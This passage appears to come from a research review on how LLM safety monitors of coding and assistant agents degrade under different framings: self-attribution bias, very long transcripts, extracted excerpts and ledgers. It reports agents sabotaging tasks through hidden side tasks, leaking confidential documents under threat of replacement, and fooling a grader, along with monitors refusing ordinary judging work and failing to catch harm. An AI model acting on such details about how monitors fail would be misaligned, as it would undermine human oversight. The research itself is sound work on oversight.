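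The models' written answers suggest why. DeepSeek's model disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. When it had to check each claim in a separate call, it rejected 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could refute most of the assurances if asked. The model seems to look for the missing check when it reads an alarm, but to treat an assurance as a reason to stop looking.

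Checking may be only part of the explanation. In those separate calls, the model also rejected 45% of the *true* warnings but only 2% of the true assurances, so it seems biased toward rejecting warnings in general. Liu and Gao tested false alarms only on repaired functions, where rejecting the warning was always correct.

These results qualify Shahriar and colleagues' conclusion but don't overturn it. A vague cue about the author or the task mostly changes how readily a model flags code, while a specific claim can also change which parts of the code the model examines, so it may miss a real flaw.

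True notes raised accuracy by only about two points. Instructions to be careful with the notes were also unreliable. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points on the first set of functions, but the gain on new functions was much smaller and not statistically significant. Checking the claims in a separate call, then showing the reviewer which ones the code contradicted, worked better. On new functions, this raised DeepSeek's catch rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model, Qwen-Plus, gained six points, which could be chance.

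### Misleading comments

In Thornton's study, by contrast, none of the eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, did significantly worse when code comments were misleading. The study used 100 short programs, each with one security flaw, and compared versions without comments to versions whose comments falsely said the code was safe. The change in the miss rate ranged from a five-point fall to a four-point rise.

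The programs were easier than the functions in the other two studies, which probably explains much of the disagreement. The commercial models caught 89% to 96% of the flaws when the code had no comments, and a comment is unlikely to change a model's answer if it contradicts a judgment the model is already confident in. Thornton wrote the programs for the test, most of them 15 to 60 lines long, and confirmed that ordinary scanning tools could detect every flaw.

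The study also had less power to detect an effect in the three weaker open models. Llama 3.3 missed 12 flaws only when the misleading comments were present and 11 others only when they were absent. With 100 programs, the comments could have raised or lowered its true miss rate by up to about nine percentage points. Because every program was flawed, the test couldn't measure false positives, so it couldn't distinguish a model's ability to tell flawed code from sound code from a general willingness to flag code.

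The same limitation affects Thornton's most successful remedy, which was to give the model a scanner's findings and ask it to verify them. This raised the share of flaws detected to 96.9% and caught 27 of 57 flaws missed earlier. Liu and Gao's true notes helped much less. But Thornton's hints always pointed to real flaws, so a hint that only made the models flag more would also have counted as a success.

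Thornton advises against removing comments before a review, because DeepSeek's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% without them. That four-point difference was not statistically significant in the main experiment, so it is weak support for the advice. Comments can matter when they are accurate. *LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges* (2026) tested models on software that moves assets between blockchains and found that restoring the original comments raised correct diagnoses from 24% to 60%. Most of the gain came where the comments revealed which check was missing, so the models may have read the answer instead of working it out.

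The description of a code change can influence a reviewer, but it also explains what the change is supposed to do. Shahriar and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, hiding the description while the model judges whether the code is secure, then showing it when the model separately judges whether the code does what its author intended.

### Code review compared with a search for misconduct

No published experiment seems to have shown monitors the same code changes twice, once as a code review and once as an explicit search for misconduct. Shahriar and colleagues came closest when they varied the task framing, but in both wordings they asked about secure coding guidelines and gave the model the role of security reviewer. They took the flaws from ordinary software projects and never asked whether anyone had acted without authorisation.

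If the same pattern held, a monitor asked to find misconduct would act like one asked to search for violations, and would flag more of both harmful and harmless changes than it would in a code review. This is only a guess, because Storf and colleagues found that a better choice of prompt helped a monitor looking for scheming to distinguish it from harmless behavior.

A direct test would need to keep the code, the description and the rest of the context the same under both requests. It would also need many harmless changes to measure false positives. Scoring the explanations as well as the verdicts would show whether either request helped the monitor find the actual problem. The changes should include both careless mistakes and deliberate sabotage, since a code reviewer can reject either without considering what the agent was trying to do.

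## Does it matter whose turn of the conversation the material appears in?

A code reviewer is normally someone who did not write the code. A company can instead ask the coding agent itself, in the same conversation, "Was that action safe?" This changes whose turn the material appears in, but its layout and the monitor's job can stay much the same.

A chat model receives text with markers that show whether each turn belongs to the user or to the assistant, which is the model itself. Developers usually train the model to write only the assistant's turns, as G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction*. A user's turn therefore contains text for the model to respond to, while an assistant's turn contains what the model has apparently already said.

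In the password case, the follow-up question would come straight after the agent's report that the status page works again. Asking at this point is a natural choice, but it can make the model a noticeably worse judge. Its appeal is partly practical, since the conversation already contains everything the agent did and nobody has to export a transcript. It also takes less compute, because the server can reuse the intermediate results it stored while processing the conversation (the KV cache) instead of processing the whole transcript again in a new one. And few formats can be more familiar to a chat model than a follow-up question.

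### One action in three places

Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all from 2025 or earlier, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. They placed the action to be rated either in a user's turn in a new conversation (fresh context) or in the model's own earlier turn (previous turn). They also tested a same-turn format, in which the model performs an action and rates it in a single reply.

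*Self-attribution bias* is the tendency to rate an action more favourably when it appears in the model's own turn than in a fresh context. For each action, the researchers calculated:

shift = rating in the model's own turn − rating in a fresh context

Two of the tests used SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with tests that show whether a fix works. In one, each model wrote a patch (a proposed fix) and rated its correctness. In the other, the researchers planted code comments that looked like notes from the maintainers and encouraged unsafe practices, such as insecure shell commands. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed this advice, then asked the model how risky each patch was and whether to approve it.

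The computer-use tests included 200 stored scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails. In another test, the model managed a company's email, was threatened with replacement and had the chance to send confidential documents to outsiders.

The clearest result comes from the correctness ratings, because the software tests supplied the right answers:

| Format | AUROC, model's own new patches | AUROC, another model's patches |
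|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | – |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |

In a fresh context, the model ranked a working patch above a broken one in about 99 of every 100 pairs. In the same-turn format, it did so in about 89. The same-turn format made the model worse at telling working patches from broken ones, whereas the changes of framing in code review mostly affected how readily it flagged problems. The model inflated its ratings of broken patches more than its ratings of working ones, so moving the threshold would not fully correct the errors.

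In one setting, self-attribution made a monitor five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch. Every patch in that test was unsafe, so the result shows that the monitor caught fewer unsafe patches, but not whether it would also have approved more safe ones.

Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as the model's own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. An average shift of a point or two would understate the danger, because a monitor that scores a serious leak at 0 will miss it at any usable threshold.

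### Telling the model who wrote it

Stating who wrote the code had little effect on the ratings. Khullar and colleagues showed models the same insecure patches in a fresh context and told them that they had written the patches, that another model had, or nothing about authorship. Each model's average ratings across these conditions typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. A designer therefore can't reproduce the bias in a test by adding "you wrote this" to the prompt.

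Authorship labels do matter in some experiments. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a study of when models change their minds, found that a model tended to stick to its own earlier answer when that answer was visible. This tendency disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. The model then changed its mind 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, not a significant difference. The two findings are compatible if a label can weaken a model's attachment to an answer but can't create one.

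Khullar and colleagues varied how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could use for private reasoning before rating insecure code. Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias either, though the bias weakened in some cases. They suggest the weakening occurred because the conversation looked less like one the model had produced, since they had removed the reasoning behind the original patch.

### Stored cases and new ones

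The bias was strongest when a model judged something it had just generated. Researchers call such cases *on-policy* and call text from another model or a person *off-policy*. Khullar and colleagues had models rate their own patches and one another's, and found that models mostly inflated the ratings of their own.

Wording alone is unlikely to explain this pattern. If the follow-up question were just a gentler prompt, it should have raised the ratings of every model's patches. The model's ignorance can't explain the result either, because the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context. A model that failed to understand a bug while writing a patch might miss it again during review, but it would also miss it in a fresh context.

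G. and Lindsey describe a possible mechanism. They measured entropy, which is low when a model assigns most of the probability to a few next tokens and high when it spreads the probability over many. Five open models each read all five models' answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, putting an answer in the assistant's turn lowered the entropy further. In the version of Llama without chat training, entropy barely differed between its own text and other text.

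They also asked Llama directly whether someone had inserted the beginning of its reply. Llama could often tell, but it used a different internal process from the one that affected its entropy. This might explain why an explicit statement of authorship has so little effect while the turn in which the material appears has a large one. The link is speculative, because G. and Lindsey used short chats with older models and did not ask the models to rate anything.

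Whatever its cause, the dependence on fresh output is a problem for anyone testing a monitor. A developer would normally collect labelled cases, insert each into an assistant's turn and ask the follow-up question. The patches in this static test usually come from other models or earlier runs. The table above suggests that the monitor could score 0.99 on such a test but only 0.92 in use.

The developer would probably choose the wrong threshold as well. Suppose the broken patches in the stored set all score 5 or less out of 10 for correctness, so the developer blocks everything below 6. If the model scores its own broken patches two points higher, those that would have scored 4 or 5 now pass.

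The comparison in the table has a weakness, because the two columns use different judges. GPT-5 rated its own patches in one, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated them in the other. The wider comparison between pairs of models makes it unlikely that the change of judge explains the whole difference, but the exact gap of 0.07 or 0.10 may not apply to another monitor.

Stored cases can still show some of the bias. All 200 computer-use scenarios were stored, yet models rated many of the actions as less risky when those actions were presented as their own. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier workshop paper on the same bias, reports that models rated a click on a phishing link as 20% less risky after researchers had forced them to make it. On stored essays, only three of the ten models became more lenient on average, while Gemma 3 27B became 2.4 points harsher. A static test could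 therefore show the bias, miss it or suggest the opposite.

### When the model notices the insertion

These mixed results may be partly because models can sometimes tell that a turn isn't theirs. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, where a prefill is text that someone else inserts into the model's turn. They found simple questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as whether it prefers independent or blockbuster games, and then inserted an answer with the opposite preference. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on the method, and never denied writing text that was its own.

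Detection in realistic agent transcripts depended heavily on incidental clues. The testing software had added hidden formatting tags to some messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that it had not written them. Some models were also more likely to claim a coding run as their own if it had succeeded. But when Wang and colleagues asked models to continue a conversation, they almost never remarked on an inserted turn. A tester can't conclude from this that a model has treated the text as its own, because models often drifted back towards their usual preference without saying anything was wrong.

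Inserted text can still have a large effect when nobody asks the model to check it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same mistake in either the user's turn or the model's own reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with it in the user's turn)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when a mistake appears in its own turn instead of the user's. For example, a model that recovered from 80% of mistakes in the user's turn but only 28% in its own would have a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special reasoning training. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake shrank it by 89.3% on average, so the models could often find the mistake but had not started checking for it.

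This seems to conflict with the weak effects that Khullar and colleagues found for stored patches. The difference is probably that they asked for a rating, which already prompts the model to look for problems, whereas Tsui let the model continue from the mistake. Tsui's results for natural errors were also much weaker. When the models' own uncorrected mistakes were moved to the user's turn, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and a new conversation can't help a model find a mistake it doesn't understand.

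### Are models lenient to their own work anyway?

Gabriel Wu, who works on OpenAI's confessions method, asked Khullar and colleagues whether models also go easier on their own actions than on other models' actions. In this method, the model answers and then reports whether it cheated or broke its instructions, and training rewards the report separately from the answer. Wu was especially interested in the previous-turn format because confessions use it.

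A simple comparison of scores would not settle this, since one model's actions may really be worse than another's. Wu suggested a calculation that allows for the difference. If S(A, B) is the average suspicion that model A assigns to model B's actions, then:

leniency to self = ½ × [S(A, B) + S(B, A)] − ½ × [S(A, A) + S(B, B)]

Suppose A gives every action two points more than B does, and B's actions deserve one point more than A's. B might then give A's actions a 3 and its own a 4, while A gives its own a 5 and B's a 6. The scores the models give themselves average 4.5, as do the scores they give each other, so the leniency is zero. If each model scored its own actions one point lower, the leniency would be 1.

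Khullar and colleagues replied with average scores for each pairing of judge and author on the code-correctness task. The models showed little systematic leniency towards their own patches in a fresh context, but they were lenient when the patches appeared in their own turn. Wu concluded that whose turn the material appears in clearly matters for confession-style monitoring. The fresh-context scores are more encouraging for designers, because they suggest that a company can use the same model as agent and monitor without much self-favouring if it moves the material to a new conversation.

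Wu also found it odd that nearly all the other models seemed to rate GPT-5's patches no higher than those of the much smaller GPT-5 Nano, and he asked whether the task was too easy or the judges too poor. These ratings are hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.99 unless the two models fixed about the same share of the problems. This is a good reason to repeat the experiment on harder cases.

Training may reduce the problem. Wu describes an experiment in which a model learned to fool a weak grader about the number of words in each line of its answer, but its confessions came to admit the wrong word counts essentially every time. False confessions also rose slightly on some other tests, so part of the general improvement from this training may come from a greater willingness to confess.

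### Which turn does the model believe?

Turn placement also affects which of two conflicting statements a model accepts. Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, wrote short conversations in which the user might say that a chair is green and the assistant that it is yellow. The user then asks for the chair's colour. Each side had the last word equally often, so a preference for the latest statement would cancel out. They scored each model as follows:

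user–assistant bias = (answers matching the user − answers matching the assistant) ÷ (answers matching either)

A score of 1 means that the model always sides with the user, and −1 means that it always sides with its own earlier turn. Among the 52 models, most of those with ordinary chat training favoured the user, led by GPT-4o at nearly 0.8. Models without chat training and models trained to reason were close to neutral. Three versions of Llama 3.1 8B illustrate the pattern, using scores calculated from the published shares:

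| Version | Conflicting numbers | Conflicting colours |
|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | −0.12 | +0.07 |
| Ordinary chat version | +0.53 | +0.95 |
| Trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning | +0.08 | +0.26 |

Pan and colleagues then trained two small chat models and found that training on human preferences between answers increased the bias towards the user, while training on worked reasoning reduced it. They also read samples of reasoning from two models, which mostly looked for the latest value, whoever had stated it. Newer models were generally more neutral, but an average can hide differences between types of value, as with GPT-5, which scored −0.12 on numbers and +0.71 on colours.

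A model could trust the user's statements over its own and still rate its own actions leniently, because user–assistant bias concerns which statement a model believes, while self-attribution bias concerns how it rates an action.

User–assistant bias could matter when a transcript moves into the user's turn, because the agent's claims, such as "Done" or "all tests passed", are then in the turn that many chat models trust more. Pan and colleagues did not test pasted transcripts, and a capable model may well distinguish a quotation from the user's own statement. It still makes sense to label the transcript as another system's record and say that nobody has verified its claims.

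### Starting a new conversation

On this evidence, the safest arrangement is to put the material in the user's turn of a new conversation, which Khullar and colleagues also suggest as a way to avoid the bias. This requires no training and no second model. They warn developers who keep the follow-up format not to rely mainly on static tests. They did not study long agent runs with many turns.

Starting a new conversation won't necessarily improve results much. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 planted errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Reviews in a new session had an F1 of 28.6%, not significantly different from the 27.1% for a single review in the original session. They scored clearly higher than a second review in the original session, which had an F1 of 21.7%.

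This is a weak test of self-attribution bias. The errors were planted, so the model was not reviewing its own mistakes, and the reviewer in the new session did not see the original request. Song also discarded one run of the original-session reviews because its records were unreliable. The advantage of a new session would have been significant with that run included.

Using a different model as the monitor may also help because it notices different things. In a later study, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found that one new-session review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two new-session reviews by Claude. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer.

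The main drawback of a new conversation is having to process the transcript again. This takes little compute for seven lines about a status page, but a run of several million tokens may take enough that a designer considers showing the monitor less of it.

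## Does cutting a long transcript into a shorter form help?

Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, but benchmarks for monitors had rarely gone past 100,000 when Martin and Roger (2026) tested monitors at the longer lengths in *Classifier Context Rot*. They conclude that tests on short transcripts probably overestimate how well monitors work.

Cutting a transcript changes only its presentation if the removed text is irrelevant to the case. Suppose the agent that published the password had spent the previous six hours on unrelated repairs. The designer could show the monitor all six hours or only the seven lines about the status page, and the monitor would have the same relevant facts either way. But nobody knows beforehand which seven lines matter, and cutting one of them would deprive the monitor of a relevant fact.

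Language models tend to do worse on long inputs. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025), in *Context Rot*, found this even on deliberately simple tasks. *CORVUS* (2026), a paper on managing coding agents' transcripts, cites evidence that models underuse the middle of a long prompt, and that length can hurt performance even when a model retrieves the right information.

### Harmful actions in very long transcripts

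Martin and Roger tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as monitors on transcripts in which a coding agent does something subtly dangerous. When they added 800,000 tokens of harmless coding sessions before these transcripts, the models missed the dangerous action 2 to 30 times more often than in the original transcripts. This ratio depends heavily on the original miss rate. For a monitor that ends up missing 60% of dangerous actions, the increase would be 30-fold if it originally missed 2%, but only twofold if it originally missed 30%.

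The monitors answered only "true" or "false", and the researchers adjusted each model's prompt until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts, but they did not measure that rate precisely. The models may therefore have become worse at distinguishing harmful transcripts from harmless ones, or just less likely to flag any long transcript. Lowering the threshold for flagging could fix the second problem, but true-or-false answers don't provide a threshold to adjust.

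Detection also depended on where the dangerous action appeared in the transcript. With 500,000 tokens of harmless activity before the action and 100,000 after it, a monitor without extended reasoning caught only 5% of the cases. The detection rate of Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning fell much less. In another test, Martin and Roger inserted one plainly harmful command into a clean session. The monitors missed it most often when it was in the middle, and at the longer length none of them caught every case.

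The researchers then tried several remedies. Reminding the monitor after every tool call to look for harmful actions helped with the plainly harmful commands, but not with the subtle cases when these had 300,000 harmless tokens on either side. Running the monitor at several points in the transcript also helped, because the harmful action was then closer to the end of what the monitor read. This can be expensive. If a designer checks a transcript of T tokens at k evenly spaced points, starting from the beginning each time, the monitor reads

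T × (k + 1) / 2

tokens in total. Ten checks of an 800,000-token transcript come to 4.4 million tokens, unless the server can reuse its earlier work.

Martin and Roger further trained GPT-4.1 on real transcripts of up to 65,000 tokens with one-line attacks inserted. The model became much better at finding attacks very similar to these, but its improvement on the subtle cases was not statistically significant. Training the model to apply an approval policy to invented logs of company spending helped slightly with the obvious attacks but made it worse on the subtle ones.

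### Monitors that see less of the record

A designer could instead show the monitor less information. Arike and colleagues (2026), in *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?*, tested this in three settings. In SHADE-Arena, agents act as personal assistants over many steps. In MLE-Sabotage, they do machine-learning engineering, and in BigCodeBench-Sabotage they solve a single Python problem. In the harmful runs, the agent had a side task as well as its main one.

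The researchers compared monitors that saw only the agent's actions, only its written reasoning, or both. A fourth monitor worked in two steps:

1. An extractor reads the actions and the reasoning, considers whether anything is suspicious and picks out the relevant passages. It does not give a score.
2. An evaluator sees only a description of the agent's main task and those passages, and gives the suspicion score.

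Arike and colleagues tested eight combinations of monitor model and setting. The monitor that saw everything did best in only one, SHADE-Arena with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the monitor. They call this the less-is-more effect. But not every cut helps. The monitor that saw only actions was never the best and was the worst in five combinations.

This effect is probably different from the one in very long transcripts, because these transcripts were only about 1,000 to 40,000 tokens long. In the ones the researchers read, the agent's reasoning often mentioned the side task openly, and the monitor then mistook it for a user request, even though it could see the user's instructions. An evaluator with a few excerpts and a task description reads less of the agent's explanation and is more likely to notice that the side task doesn't match the assigned one.

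### How much the two-step method gains

The idea came from Aether, a research group whose members also worked on the later study. The group had noticed that a monitor would quote an incriminating passage and then give the run a very low suspicion score. The table shows how much the two-step method raised the catch rate on the Python problems over the best other monitor, with all monitors at a 1% false positive rate.

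| Extractor and evaluator | Cases | Aether's first test | Arike and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini for both | All | +12.0 points | +16.8 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini for both | Harder cases only | +18.2 | +19.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, then GPT-4.1 | All | +27.3 | +31.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, then GPT-4.1 | Harder cases only | +38.1 | +39 |

Because the false positive rate is fixed, these gains mean the evaluator was better at separating harmful runs from harmless ones, not just flagging more of everything. The last two rows also include the benefit of a stronger model, which the other monitors did not have. Adding that model takes fairly little compute because it reads only the excerpts.

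On easy cases in Aether's test, the two-step method did only about as well as averaging the scores of two earlier monitors. It helped more on harder cases but still missed many of them. For one agent, the average caught fewer than 8% of the harder cases in four of six test conditions, and the two-step method caught less than half of them in five of the six.

Aether changed the evaluator's instructions as well as shortening its input. It told the evaluator to look for departures from the stated problem, explained what scores of 0, 50 and 100 meant, and asked it to use the whole range. Telling a single monitor to look for departures, and showing it more of the agent's original instructions, helped a little, but it still performed far worse than the two-step method. Asking it to quote passages before scoring made no significant difference. These controls are useful, but they don't test the effect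 of the new scale. Finer scores can help by themselves at a false positive rate of 1%, because no threshold can separate harmful runs from harmless ones that receive the same round number.

The weak point is the extractor, which in SHADE-Arena often classified the side task as harmless and left out the most suspicious passages, so the evaluator never received them. Aether found the same problem in the two kinds of Python case with the lowest catch rates. Replacing the extractor with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning on, raised the gain on the harder cases from 18.2 to 27.8 points. Arike and colleagues say they are not ready to recommend the method for practical use.

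A monitor can also choose its own evidence as it works. *SCOUT* (2026) describes a judge for agents that operate a computer. The judge receives the list of actions and chooses which screenshots to retrieve. It detected unsafe runs much better than a judge that received only the last screenshot. It also did better than a judge that received every screenshot, which used about 2.8 times as many tokens. The three judges differ in other ways, so selection may not explain the whole difference. Without the list of actions, *SCOUT*'s judge was less accurate and used more tokens, apparently because it had to work out what had happened from the screenshots.

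### A ledger in place of the transcript

The most thorough way to shorten a transcript is to replace it with a *ledger*, a short record of what the agent did. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, had one model write the ledger and another judge it. They started from harmless SHADE-Arena runs in which an agent pays back a user's friends, and lengthened them to more than 50,000 tokens with extra email and file searches. Each harmful run had a harmless twin that differed only in the violation, such as a payment to the wrong person. The judge gave scores from 1 to 5, and the main measure was

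suspicion gap = average score of harmful runs − average score of harmless runs

A gap of zero means the monitor is no more suspicious of harmful runs than of harmless ones. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the whole transcript, the gap fell to nearly zero in the longest runs. With the ledger, the gap stayed above 1.5 for most types of violation. Haiku 3.5, the weakest of the seven Claude models tested, gained little from the ledger on the more complex types.

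These results may be due to differences in the prompts, which are printed in the paper, rather than to the shorter records. The monitor that read the whole transcript had general instructions to look for suspicious behaviour, including the statement that "actions without explicit authorizations are not suspicious". This could explain why it did poorly at every length on two of the four types of violation, one of which was spending money from a budget the user had ruled out. The ledger's writer had a separate prompt for each type, with instructions such as to verify the recipient.

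For three of the four types, the writer also had to end its ledger with "pass" or "fail". The second model had instructions to trust the ledger and give a 1 for a pass and at least a 4 for a fail. In those cases, the model that read the full transcript had already made the judgement, so much of the improvement may come from telling a model what to check.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, found that telling models what to check can help a great deal even when the length stays the same. Several models judged short exchanges in which an assistant might have given a customer somebody else's data. In one version, the leaked value was obviously of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. The models' balanced accuracy on this version, the average of the catch rate and the share of harmless cases they cleared, rose from 58.9% to 83.8% when the instructions told them to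 check whether the value suited the field.

### When the monitor refuses

The ledger also affected how often a monitor refused to judge a transcript. One type of violation in Yang and colleagues' test was a large forbidden payment split into smaller ones. When asked to judge the full transcript, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused every time for transcripts under 40,000 tokens and 87% of the time for those over 50,000. The researchers think the model mistook the task for a request to help launder money. Asking for a neutral log of repeated payments prevented these refusals.

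The change of task may not fully explain the improvement. The ledger prompts also said that the transcript was synthetic and made for controlled testing, which could have made the model less cautious. A company couldn't honestly say that about its own transcripts. The neutral wording also sometimes led the judge to miss the pattern in a plain list of payments and give it a low score.

How the software counts refusals also matters. The ledger's judge had to give any refusal text a 5, the highest score, whereas Storf and colleagues recorded a missing score as the middle of their scale. Treating a refusal as an alarm keeps refused runs from going unflagged, but it will produce many false alarms if the monitor also refuses on harmless runs.

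### A ledger written before the rule exists

Researchers from the same university addressed the main weakness of that experiment in *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026). Their writer never sees the rule that the reader will later check, and is instructed not to make judgements. The reader gets one rule and the ledger, but not the transcript. Both are the same version of Gemma 4, a 12-billion-parameter model. The main test used 900 agent runs and eight sets of rules, which included a ban on emailing anyone the user had not mentioned.

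The ledger gave significantly higher AUROC than the full transcript on four of the eight sets and no significant difference on the others. This table includes some of those sets and a separate test on computer use, where the ledger did worse:

| Test | Ledger | Full transcript | Ledger plus full action log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant tasks, one forbidden action | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Assistant tasks, rules that combine facts | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
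| Customer service, one forbidden action | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Customer service, same rules in plain words | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Sabotage during computer use | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The last column is the best evidence here that extra text can make a reader perform worse. The reader given both the ledger and the log did clearly worse on two of these tests than the reader given only the ledger.

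At a false positive rate of at most 10%, the ledger reader caught 60% of the violations of the rules that combine facts. The same model caught 6% from the full transcript, and a larger model with 31 billion parameters caught 45%. Most of the ledger's advantage on these rules came from the one about unmentioned recipients, where its AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.59 for the same model with the full transcript. The two were much closer on the other three rules.

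Reasoning could largely replace the ledger. Nagarajan and colleagues found no significant difference between using the ledger and using the full transcript when the model with the transcript first listed the relevant actions. Apollo Research similarly found that written-out reasoning was the only part of a monitoring prompt that clearly improved the ranking of transcripts. A ledger may help mainly because someone has already found and organised the actions.

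Writing the ledger once and reusing it for several rules saves tokens. Reading a ledger for an assistant task takes about 2,100 tokens, compared with 30,000 for the transcript. Checking eight rules separately takes 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with a ledger, including the tokens used to write it, and 240,000 without one. For a single rule, using a ledger takes slightly more tokens than reading the transcript. The saving also depends on checking the rules one at a time. In one test that put ten rules in a single request, rereading the transcript took about as many tokens as using a ledger.

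One result bears a little on familiarity. When Nagarajan and colleagues rewrote the rules in plain language, without tool names, the full-transcript reader's AUROC fell by between 0.05 and 0.16, while the ledger reader's changed by less than 0.02. A plain rule is probably easier to match with a prose account than with a log of tool calls. But the ledger was also far shorter than the transcript, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of prose from that of length. The experiments on shortening vary the length of the record, what it includes and how the monitor's job is divided, but none ranks its formats by familiarity.

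The prose ledger also did better than a form with seven fixed sections. In an audit of 611 actions, the prose version kept the recipient, amount or file together with the action 71% of the time, while the form did so 30% of the time. In one case the form reduced ten purchases to a single line and lost the amount needed to apply a spending rule.

### Facts that disappear

Ledgers failed most clearly on computer use, where the evidence was mostly in file contents and command outputs. These made up most of the log, and the ledgers tended to omit them. Ledgers also did worse on two rules about the content of messages. In one set of customer-service runs, both the user and the agent could operate tools, and the ledgers often failed to record which of them had acted, which caused false alarms.

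The password case has the same weakness. A reasonable ledger entry might be "The agent copied the settings file to the public folder to repair the status page." This is accurate and names the file, but it would read the same if the file contained only the region, so no reader could use it to tell the leak from a harmless repair.

Xu uses a formula that makes this limit precise:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

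TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently harmful and harmless cases are distributed over the possible records. It is 1 if no record could come from both kinds of case, and 0 if every record is equally likely under both. For the ledger entry above, TV is 0, so the limit is 50%, the same as guessing. Cutting a record can lower TV but never raise it, so a shorter record can help only if the monitor was not making full use of the longer one.

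Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this loss in *TRACE* by keeping the transcript. They train a model to compress the run into 16 lists of numbers, which the judge receives along with the full text. As the input grew to more than 8,000 words, their system's score on a long-context safety test fell from 79% to 76%, while the score of a system with a running text memory fell from 78% to 55%. But 8,000 words is far less than 500,000 tokens, and nobody can read the lists of numbers to find out what the judge relied on.

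Cutting a run into pieces is particularly risky when harm spreads over many steps. Kurady and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compositional Policy Violations* that a whole run can break the rules even when every step complies with them. A monitor that judges each piece separately, as the Shanghai researchers' workaround for ShieldGemma did in *AgentDoG*, will miss such a pattern. A ledger can preserve the pattern if the writer records every step. On a rule against payments totalling more than $100, the ledger reader in Nagarajan and colleagues' study had an AUROC of 0.97, slightly better than the same model with the full transcript. But on customer-service rules that required counting orders and adding up amounts, the larger model with the full transcript did better than the ledger reader.

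No one has tested these shortened records at the lengths where Martin and Roger found the worst failures. The assistant runs in Nagarajan and colleagues' study had a median length of about 28,000 tokens. An extractor or a ledger's writer still has to read the whole transcript, and at 800,000 tokens it might miss the same action that a monitor would. Martin and Roger tested only harmful actions confined to a short stretch of the transcript. It is still unknown how well any monitor, with or without a ledger, detects harm spread across half a million tokens. Nagarajan and colleagues advise organisations to keep the original transcripts and have a person read them before any serious decision.

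## What is lost when a safety question is recast as a different task?

Shortening a transcript can remove facts the monitor needs, but giving the monitor a different job can cause errors even when every fact is still there. Code reviewers and content moderators each have a standard for what counts as a problem, and a model that has learned their jobs has probably learned their standards too.

### Three jobs, three standards

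The table gives the verdicts one might expect on the password case and four variations of it. The cases are invented, and each reader is assumed to have all the facts.

| What the agent did | Code reviewer | Content moderator | Misconduct monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published a file with the live password | Flag | Flag | Flag, unless it looks only for hidden agendas |
| Published a file with a dummy password, as the user asked | Probably flag | Probably flag | Pass |
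| Repaired the page with clumsy code | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| Displayed a customer's abusive message, as the user asked | Pass | Flag | Pass |
| Opened the payroll file for no reason and changed nothing | Pass | Pass | Flag |

All three would normally flag the live password, so a designer who tested only cases like that might think the jobs were interchangeable. The payroll case is the most worrying. It contains no code to review and no text to moderate, so a monitor could do either of those jobs perfectly and still miss it. The dummy password, by contrast, causes a false alarm about something the user requested.

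A designer could try to correct for this in the instructions, for example by telling a code reviewer to flag only unauthorised actions. That works only if the model follows the written standard instead of the one it learned.

### Changing the definition of "unsafe"

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested this with 13 judges, ten of them general models and three trained specifically to classify content as safe or unsafe. They varied the background information and the safety definition that came with each case, and measured two properties:

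context sensitivity = share of verdicts that change when the judge also gets background information

steerability = share of verdicts that change when the definition of "unsafe" changes

They also compared the verdicts with human labels, since a judge can change its mind and be wrong.

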